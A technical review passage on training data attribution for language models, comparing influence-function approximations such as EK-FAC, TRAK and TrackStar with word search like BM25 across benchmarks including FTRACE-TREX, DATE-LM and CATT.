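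The derivation assumes that the weights sit at a true minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ so that the inverse exists. But damping also changes the scores of A and B, which become 0.73 and 0.77 when $\lambda = 1$, and A scores higher than B when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25. The formula also treats documents as independent, so it can greatly understate the effect of removing every document that contains the same fact.

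### What each approximation simplifies

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, and one document's gradient takes up 32 GB. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that computing the gradients of all the training documents costs about as much as one pass of training, often over a million dollars. The main methods differ in how they treat the Hessian and how much of each gradient they keep.

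| Method | In place of the inverse Hessian | Document gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | nothing | full or compressed |
| TracIn | nothing, but adds up several checkpoints | full or compressed |
| EK-FAC | two small matrices per layer, with corrected scales | full |
| TRAK | inverse built from compressed gradients | compressed by one random matrix |
| LoGra | the same, separately for each layer | compressed by two small matrices per layer |
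| TrackStar | the same, adjusted for the type of query | compressed as in LoGra, then scaled to length one |
| SOURCE | a filter that depends on how long training lasted | full or compressed, at several checkpoints |

TracIn estimates a document's influence over the course of training, not just at the end. A training step on document $d$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_d$, which lowers the target's loss by about $\eta\, g_q^\top g_d$. TracIn adds up these reductions over saved checkpoints, so it can detect a document's contribution to a fact the model learned early, even if the gradients have almost vanished by the end of training. However, it doesn't account for how later training changes the effect of an earlier step.

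SOURCE accounts for some of that later training. In the version that Yu and colleagues implement, a direction with curvature $\mu$ gets the weight

$$F(\mu) = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta\mu)^{m}}{\mu}$$

for a stretch of $m$ training steps. After enough steps this approaches $1/\mu$, as in the influence function. In a direction with little curvature it stays close to $\eta m$, as in TracIn. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the stretch lasts 100 steps. For the two curvatures in the example, 4 and 0.5, the weights are 0.246 and 0.79, while the influence function uses 0.25 and 2. Training has had time to settle the first weight but not the second, so SOURCE avoids the assumption that both have reached their minimum.

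EK-FAC keeps more of the curvature. A layer that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million weights, and its part of the Hessian has about 281 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this block by combining two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A further pass over the data corrects the scale of each direction, although Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from this step and omitted it. Because full gradients are too large to store, the software must recompute them for each new batch of queries. In a test on a small GPT-2 by Li and colleagues, recomputing them took 20 hours, while searching stored LoGra gradients took three and a half minutes.

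TRAK makes gradients small enough to store by multiplying each one by a random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. It then replaces the Hessian with $\Phi^\top\Phi$, where each row of $\Phi$ is one document's compressed gradient. This Gauss–Newton approximation requires no second derivatives. However, for an 8-billion-parameter model and compressed gradients of about 4,000 numbers, the random matrix would take up 128 TB. LoGra needs only about 1 GB, because a layer's gradient is a sum of products of inputs and output gradients, and LoGra compresses each factor before multiplying them.

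TrackStar adds several corrections to this scheme. It divides each gradient entry by its typical size during training, so that a few extreme entries do not dominate. It also reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share. Without this step, if every query had the form "X is located in the following country", documents that merely resemble the template would rank highly. It then scales every gradient to length one, since long and irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. The resulting score is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, which can rank documents but no longer estimates how far the target's log-probability would fall.

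### Scale

Nobody has yet applied these methods to a very large model and its whole pretraining corpus at once. Chang and colleagues came closest in the amount of data, using an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of C4. Their index of compressed gradients is 87 TB. At the same size per document, an index for the 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, would be about 750 TB.

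Li and colleagues applied their method, LoRIF, to Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, but searched 3.8 million fine-tuning examples rather than its pretraining data. LoRIF compresses each stored gradient further by storing a 64-by-64 matrix as the product of a column and a row, which takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. They use the savings to start from a larger matrix, which improves the scores. At the most accurate setting, scoring 1,000 queries took 14 minutes. They leave validation at pretraining scale to future work.

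The largest model on which attribution methods have been run so far has 110 billion parameters. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on it using four H200 GPUs, but this was a speed test on 512 sequences of 512 tokens each. Other researchers have applied EK-FAC to a 35-billion-parameter model, using a sample of the pretraining data.

### How averaging buries the decisive tokens

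A document's gradient is a sum over its token positions, so its influence score also splits into one score per token:

$$\mathcal{I}(d,q) = \sum_t \tau_t, \qquad \tau_t = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_{d,t},$$

where $g_{d,t}$ is the part of the gradient that comes from position $t$. These scores do not say what would happen if someone deleted a single token from the document, since the model's vectors at each position also contain information from earlier words. They show where in the document the score comes from.

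A document's loss is usually an average over its tokens, and so is its score. Suppose a 200-token article says that the bridge opened in 1947. Three tokens in that statement score 5 each, and the rest of the article's tokens score zero, so the average is 0.075. In an unrelated article of the same length, every token scores 0.1 because the style resembles the query. The unrelated article ranks higher even though no part of it supports the answer, a problem Yu and colleagues call dilution.

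Adding up the scores instead of averaging them creates another problem, because weak matches can accumulate. When Chang and colleagues asked why their model had wrongly identified "Présent" as English, one of the top three results was a web page that repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times.

### The log-odds correction

The decisive tokens also start with a disadvantage, which comes from the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, $L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds,

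$$L_{\text{NLO}} = -\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -\log p + \log(1-p).$$

Differentiating both with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{NLO}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p} - \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of every token that the model predicts confidently. A token with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1% of its gradient, and a token with a probability of 0.10 keeps 90%. If the model has learned the bridge's date from an article, it will probably predict that date confidently when it processes the article again, so the tokens it learned the date from are among those whose gradients cross-entropy shrinks most.

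| Token in the article | Probability | Log-odds score | Cross-entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1947" | 0.99 | 6.0 | 0.06 |
| "famous" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The correction matters when applied to the documents. If the target is a single token, its factor of $1-p$ multiplies every document's score equally, so it cannot change the ranking.

TRAK uses log-odds gradients, but then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, which roughly restores cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues' correction leaves out this factor. Chang and colleagues had earlier applied the factor to each token separately and found that log-odds and cross-entropy gave almost the same results. This is expected from the equation, because multiplying a token's log-odds gradient by $1-p$ gives its cross-entropy gradient.

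A theoretical objection to the correction is that a score with log-odds gradients no longer estimates the influence function, which describes the effect of removing a document's contribution to the training loss. That contribution is cross-entropy, whose gradient includes the factor $1-p$. The corrected score may still be more useful, because the influence function describes only a very small reduction in a document's weight. If removing the articles about the bridge lowered the probability of "1947" from 0.99 to 0.50, the factor would grow from 0.01 to 0.50 along the way, and its starting value would greatly understate the effect. Input attribution has the same problem when gradients are taken in a flat region.

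Yu and colleagues combine the correction with an aggregation rule that scores a document by the average of its $k$ highest token scores, with $k = 10$ in many of their tests. In the example with the two articles, averaging the top three token scores gives 5 for the relevant article and 0.1 for the other. In one of their own examples, a document teaches how to sort objects into two queues. The highest cross-entropy scores were for the names of the objects, while the highest log-odds scores were for the words for the queues, which were the answer to the query.

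The rule drops negative scores, so a document with one token at 3 and another at −5 can look supportive. It also favours long documents, which have more chances to contain a high score by luck. If token scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would be about 2.5 in a 100-token document and 3.2 in a 1,000-token one. The generated articles in one of Yu and colleagues' two tasks are all 109 to 170 words long, so that task can't show how much this length bias matters in a corpus of mixed lengths.

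### Training on the output and watching the documents

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the direction of the calculation. They change the model slightly using the generated output, and then check which training samples the change affects:

1. Starting from the trained model, take ten gradient steps that make the output more likely.
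2. Starting again from the trained model, take ten steps that make it less likely.
3. Compute the loss of every training sample under both altered models.
4. Rank the samples by the absolute difference between their two losses.

They justify this by the mirrored influence hypothesis, which Ko and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that the influence of a training sample on an output is close to the influence the output would have on that sample. For small steps, this follows from the influence function. Each step moves the weights by $\mp\eta F^{-1}g_q$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a stand-in for the Hessian that limits damage to what the model already knows. After one step in each direction, the sample's two losses differ by about

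$$2\eta\, \big|g_d^\top F^{-1} g_q\big|,$$

which is the size of the influence score with $F$ in place of $H$, multiplied by a constant.

With a step size of 0.1 and the earlier Hessian as $F$, documents A, B and C score 0.30, 0.43 and 0.35. C now ranks above A, although C makes the target less likely and A makes it more likely. The scores don't show this difference because Berdoz and colleagues take the absolute value, to capture influence in both directions. Keeping the sign would take no extra computation.

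The method needs only the losses of individual training samples, not their gradients. The target can be a whole passage. Differences in each token's log-probability show which part of a sample was affected most. In one example, a model wrote that ancient Rome was a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome", and the top-ranked training sample contained the same phrase, with the largest differences on those words. But a token with a probability of 0.99 has little room to rise, so confident tokens again contribute less than their log-odds would suggest.

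The main limitation is that the method needs two passes over the entire training corpus for each output it explains. TrackStar, by contrast, needs a pass to fit its corrections and build an index, which it can then search for any number of queries of the same kind. Berdoz and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2-style models with corpora of 230 million and 2 million tokens, and they acknowledge that it is impractical for industrial models.

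### Searching for similar text

A much cheaper option is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. The standard method is BM25, which scores a document $d$ by the query words $w$ it contains:

$$\sum_{w} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\, \frac{f_w\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_w + k_1\big(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{\ell}\,\big)}.$$

Here $f_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average document length, and $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. With the common settings $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, a word that occurs once in a document of average length adds 1.0 times its IDF to the score, and a word that occurs ten times adds only 2.2 times its IDF.

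Other methods compare meanings instead of words. Gecko is a separate model that turns each text into a vector, so texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. RepSim uses the language model's own vectors, typically the final layer's vector for the last token. Both can find an article that gives the bridge's date in different words.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for exact matches, which makes it fast enough for a corpus of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It first sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. It then finds the longest match for a piece of the response by looking up where that piece would fall in the sorted list. The best match must be one of the two neighbouring entries, because alphabetical order puts texts with the same beginning together. OLMoTrace keeps the matching spans made up of the rarest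 words, about 23 for a typical response of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span and ranks them by BM25. The slowest steps, up to retrieving the documents, take about 4.5 seconds.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables in code breaks a long match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

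None of these searches estimates how the output would change if a document were missing from the training data. BM25 would return the same article about the bridge for a model that had not been trained on it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents OLMoTrace finds as having a causal effect on the output, or even as supporting evidence for it.

Influence scores can also pick out documents that no reader would cite as evidence. For a prompt about Disneyland being named after Walt Disney, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top result was a passage saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage does not mention Disneyland, but the model may have learned from it that places often share a name with their founders. It is harder to defend another top result, an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which TrackStar returned for a prompt about Cadillac's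 origin in Detroit.

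## Benchmarks for training data attribution

To score an attribution method, a benchmark needs to establish which documents really influenced an output, and a trained model contains no record of this. Researchers find out in three ways:

- They retrain the model without the documents that the method ranks highest, and measure how much the output changes.
- They train many models on random subsets of the data, and check whether the method's scores predict the differences between them.
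- They teach a model invented facts, and check whether the method finds the documents that state them.

Benchmarks based on retraining or on random subsets of the training data measure influence directly, but they require many training runs. Benchmarks based on invented facts require only one trained model, but the documents that state a fact aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the model most.

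### Retraining without the top-ranked documents

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a typical retraining test. The researchers rank training passages by their total influence on 50 test passages, remove the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tune GPT-2 again with five random seeds. Losing any training data can make a model worse, so they separately test removing the same number of random passages. The ranking is informative only if removing its top passages makes the model worse than removing random ones does.

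The test can handle redundancy because it removes a group of documents together. If ten articles give 1947 as the bridge's opening date, removing all ten should greatly reduce the probability of "1947", but a method that finds only nine may cause almost no change. However, the test doesn't evaluate documents further down the ranking, and every new method or target needs new training runs, so studies often test few targets. Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20 to 100 training samples for four generated passages. Removing the samples chosen by their method raised the loss more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar, but four passages are too few to rank the methods.

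### The linear datamodelling score

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) tests all of a method's scores, not just the highest. Researchers train models on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$, each typically containing half of the data. As *FrED* (2026) sets out, the method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the documents in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results:

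$$\mathrm{LDS} = \mathrm{Spearman}_{j}\Big(\sum_{d \in S_j} \tau(d),\; f(S_j)\Big),$$

where $\tau(d)$ is a document's score and $f(S_j)$ is the target's log-probability under the model trained on $S_j$. Suppose a method gives documents A, B, C and D scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1.

| Training subset | Predicted | Log-probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | −0.4 |
| A, D | 2 | −0.9 |
| B, C | 1 | −0.7 |
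| C, D | −1 | −2.0 |

The method puts the two middle subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8.

These tests are small because they require many training runs. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained 100 language models from scratch on random halves of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) fine-tuned 100 copies of a model with only 14 million parameters. The paper's method scored 0.11 on this test after a wide search for the best settings.

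Good attributions can still score low, because two models trained on the same subset differ by chance. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this noise divides the correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $R$ is the number of training runs per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the data. The paper derives this for the ordinary correlation, but it also holds approximately for the rank correlation. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, $\lambda$ is about 0.39, so a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.34 with one run per subset. For an image classifier with a $\lambda$ of 3.43, the same true correlation would appear as 0.19.

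For a single target, the noise lowers every method's score by the same factor, so it doesn't favour one method over another. But it makes scores hard to compare between papers that use different numbers of runs. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

Redundancy is a more basic problem, as it is for ContextCite's random deletions. If ten articles state the same date, 100 random halves of the data will probably all include at least one of them, so the LDS won't test what happens when the model can't learn the date.

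The LDS also tests only predictions made by adding up the scores of individual training examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different effects of the data can produce the same individual scores. Suppose a question needs two facts, and documents A and B both state the first while C and D both state the second. A model trained on two of the four documents can answer only if it has one from each pair, as it does in four of the six possible subsets. Since the four documents are equally useful, each gets the same score, and adding the scores predicts the same result for all six subsets.

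### FTRACE-TREX and the early success of word search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They took sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, hid the subject or object of a fact, and fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5 to fill the gap. The main test used only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, the correct attributions are the training sentences that state it.

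The main measure of success was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the rank of the first right answer, averaged over all questions. If the first right answers to three questions rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58.

BM25, a word-matching search method, had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the gradient method TracIn and 0.68 for the best combination of gradients and internal vectors. The comparison favoured TracIn because it had to rank only a few hundred candidates per question, including every right answer, while BM25 searched the full set.

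This result was discouraging for gradient methods at the time, but there were signs that the benchmark favored keyword search. Akyürek and colleagues built a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, from invented entities with several spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On that dataset, TracIn's MRR was 1.00 and BM25's was 0.88. *FASTTRACK* (2024) later found that BM25's precision and recall on FTRACE-TREX fell sharply when a program paraphrased the questions.

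TracIn did better with gradients from the model's original pretraining (0.62) than with gradients from fine-tuning (0.49), although the model had learned the tested facts in fine-tuning. Its scores may therefore have reflected the similarity of the texts more than what the model learned from them.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues distinguished whether a document states the fact from whether it affects the model, which the early benchmark had treated as one question. To measure the effect on the model, they used what they call a tail-patch test, in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and measured the rise in the target's probability. The table shows results first with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates and then with all of C4.

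| Documents chosen by | MRR, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Annotations | – | 0.52% | – | – |

Keyword search is still better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but the documents TrackStar finds influence the model more, even more than the annotated sentences do.

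The tail-patch test suits gradient methods, since the effect of one small training step is roughly the dot product of two gradients. But on C4, a gradient dot product without TrackStar's scaling to length one raised the probability by only 0.04%. The test also measures the effect of training on a document once more, which may be small for the document that originally taught the model the fact.

Yu and colleagues answered this objection with a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and picked 50 facts it had learned. They then removed 11,522 training examples, as many as state those facts, and retrained the model with up to eight seeds. The corrected versions use the log-odds loss from the previous section, and those of EK-FAC and the gradient dot product also keep only the ten highest token scores. Drops in accuracy are in percentage points.

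| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Gradient dot product | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, corrected | 18% | 23 | 7.7 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, corrected | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, corrected | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

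Removing every sentence that states the facts lowered performance by only 9 points. mT5 was pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned these facts already. Removing the examples selected by the corrected EK-FAC lowered performance five times as much, although they included barely a quarter of the annotated examples. BM25 therefore won in 2022 by finding the annotated sentences, most of which the model did not depend on. The log-odds loss alone made TRAK's removals 4.9 times as damaging, the largest gain of the three methods.

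The last column shows a drawback of these gains. Some of the documents that EK-FAC ranks highly help the model answer a type of question, such as where people were born, so removing them also harms other facts. The drop on the 50 facts is about three times the drop on similar ones for EK-FAC, six times for BM25, and eight times for the annotated examples. Someone who wants to remove one false date without harming the model's other knowledge may prefer the weaker but more specific selection.

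### DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data that improves a model, finding fewer than 100 toxic or unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones, and tracing facts with swapped names. Swapping names, such as Canada for Italy, reduces the overlap that word search relies on.

The benchmark covers gradient dot products and cosine similarities, and the influence approximations EK-FAC and DataInf. It also includes LESS, which compares gradients by cosine similarity, and MATES, which trains a small model to predict influence. The methods that don't estimate influence include BM25, RepSim and, for some tasks, specialised classifiers. The table compares the best result of each kind in five settings. Higher scores are better in all five.

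| Task and model | Best attribution method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data, 1B model after 30,000 steps (average accuracy) | Gradient cosine, 50.3 | Classifier of educational value, 50.6 |
| Choosing fine-tuning data, Llama 3 8B (accuracy on the exam questions of MMLU) | LESS, 60.0 | Weighted RepSim, 62.4 |
| Finding unsafe examples, Llama 3.1 8B | LESS, 0.63 | RepSim, 0.99 |
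| The same, with safe look-alikes added | Gradient cosine, 0.44 | WildGuard, a safety classifier, 0.82 |
| Tracing facts, Llama 3.1 8B (recall in the top 50) | Gradient cosine, 0.63 | RepSim, 0.63 |

No method is best on every benchmark, and the differences between methods in data selection are also small. On MMLU, three random selections of fine-tuning data gave accuracies of 59.4, 60.2 and 60.9, and LESS did no better than random selection, although it used about eleven times as much computation.

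The look-alikes are conversations in which the model refuses an unsafe request. They resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style, and every attribution method wrongly selected many of them. WildGuard's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. It detects unsafe text directly, without using gradients to infer what made the model unsafe.

Fact tracing is the task closest to the editor's question. Results on it are more mixed than the *DATE-LM* paper's claim that attribution methods consistently beat word search and RepSim. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient cosine had a recall of 0.63 and RepSim was level with it, while BM25 reached 0.31 and the plain gradient dot product only 0.23. Attribution methods had a clearer lead on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, where recall was 0.50 for LESS, 0.38 for RepSim and 0.31 for BM25.

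### CATT: changing one property at a time

FTRACE-TREX and *DATE-LM* differ in their models, documents and questions all at once, so their conflicting results are hard to explain. Yu and colleagues designed the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), released in October 2026, to vary these properties separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented knowledge of two kinds:

- **Functions.** Each function has a newly created name and always returns the same newly created answer token. The training documents describe it in the style of tutorials, test files, cheat sheets and so on. The test question, "The output of f(x) is", uses wording that never appears in those documents.
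- **Routing rules.** Each rule sends one category of objects to the Cedar or the Birch queue according to a single property. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch. The questions use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

The main experiments use 50 facts, each stated in $N$ documents. The measure is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appear among the method's top $N$. For the functions, the standard versions of the methods gave these results:

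| Method | $N=1$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ | $N=30$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall collapses largely because the method compresses gradients. The standard version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and keeping 126,976 raises recall at $N=50$ from 0.07 to 0.51. EK-FAC and both versions of TRAK still lose much of their recall as the number of documents per fact grows.

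An accurate method should show part of this decline. The number of training steps stays about the same, so the model trains on each fact roughly 200 times in every configuration. At $N=1$ it trains on one document 200 times, while at $N=50$ it trains on each of 50 documents four times. Each document then contributes less to what the model learns, so its influence is harder to distinguish from noise.

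The distractors are single lines, such as "The output of g(x) is v", that copy the form of the question and give the right answer token but for a different function. Adding one per document lowered TRAK's recall to almost zero and EK-FAC's average from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25 still averaged 0.96, because the question's function name appears in the right documents and in none of the distractors.

Yu and colleagues then applied their corrections to the loss and the token scores. In one run with distractors and $N=50$, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01 without either correction. Keeping the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and both changes together raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all three settings, the average gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product.

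| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The gains are uneven, and the routing rules remain difficult, perhaps because the evidence for a rule is spread over several worked cases instead of contained in a single answer token.

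Distractors are harmful partly because they are short, at about 12 tokens compared with about 240 for an ordinary document. Averaging token scores over the whole text therefore favours distractors, whose few tokens closely match the question. With the log-odds loss, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raises the gradient dot product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85, without any token selection.

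### DataDignity

Word search does well on CATT because the questions contain distinctive names from the right documents. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) designed the FakeWiki benchmark to remove this kind of shortcut. It contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, each with five short questions. They continued training nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and on rewritten versions of them.

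The benchmark also contains "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and style but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. A method that matches topics will rank these documents highly, but they never count as correct. The questions come in a plain form and four reworded forms. The table shows how often a correct document appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

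| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal vectors for each document. ScoringModel learns to match answers to documents, using both the text and the model's internal vectors. ScoringModel beat the best text search in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question form. But it needs training examples with known sources. Li and colleagues took these from 80% of the articles, but an editor investigating an ordinary model would have none.

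These results don't show how DataDignity's methods compare with the others in this section. The eleven text searches don't include BM25, and Li and colleagues tested no gradient methods. The two word-overlap searches used MinHash, which measures the share of text that two passages have in common. That share is tiny when a short answer is compared with a whole article, so the near-zero scores of these two searches are weak evidence about word search in general.

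The labels also show support rather than influence. The training data apparently included the anti-documents too, so a wrong answer could come from an altered fact while the label still points to the original article. Li and colleagues warn against treating a high rank as a definitive causal claim.

### Why the rankings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a correct answer. BM25 leads when the correct documents are those that state a fact, but the better gradient methods beat it when the correct documents are those whose removal changes the model. FTRACE-TREX shows both results on the same corpus, so changing the measure is enough to reverse the ranking.

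The wording of the questions also matters. BM25 is nearly perfect when a question contains a name that only the right documents use, as in CATT, and does worse when spellings vary or the benchmark swaps entities. RepSim also depends on form. It found 63% of the right documents with *DATE-LM*'s largest model but averaged 10% on CATT's functions. It compares the vectors at the last token, and the last word of a CATT cheat sheet or test file has little to do with the question.

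A third influence is the number of competing documents. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK, its MRR was 0.40 with about 300 distractors per question and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences as candidates. A method that ranks the right document above 99.9% of the others succeeds in the small test but may still rank about 20,000 wrong documents ahead of the right one in the large test.

Two benchmarks may test different versions of a method under the same name. TRAK's results in CATT depend on the compression, and its results in FTRACE-TREX depend on the loss. CATT's version of TrackStar lacks two of the original's corrections, including one that reduces the weight of directions shared by all the questions. This may partly explain why it gained so little with distractors.

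### From invented facts to pretraining

In pretraining tests on C4, as in fine-tuning tests, word search finds more statements of a fact than gradient methods do, but the documents that gradient methods find have more effect on the model. The gap in finding statements may narrow as models improve, because TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training.

The corrections to the loss and the token scores are less certain to carry over. Yu and colleagues tested them only on fine-tuned models. The log-odds loss helps most with tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly, which are common after training on the same fact 200 times. Chang and colleagues' model was trained on each C4 passage only twice, so it would have been less confident about a rare fact, and the correction would probably matter less. For facts that appear thousands of times in C4, it could matter just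 as much.

Fine-tuning on invented facts also changes the model in ways that ordinary training doesn't. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after one of the function datasets and to 19.7% after the version with distractors. A model that has lost other knowledge may store and use its remaining facts differently from a model that learned them among billions of other sentences.

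A pretrained model may also get an answer from documents that don't state it, as in the Disneyland example. For facts that appear 100 to 1,000 times in C4, about 40% of TrackStar's top results stated the fact, and another 40% only mentioned one of the names in it or part of one. The model may have used such documents to learn which answers are common, or which names go with which countries. Benchmarks built on invented facts deliberately rule out this kind of guessing, so they can't test whether a method would detect it.

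Wrong answers are probably the most likely to be guesses. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten results included a passage that supported the answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the dataset expected "comedian". For most of the others, the results only partly matched the question. If a model wrongly says that a bridge opened in 1947, the training data may contain no article with that mistake.
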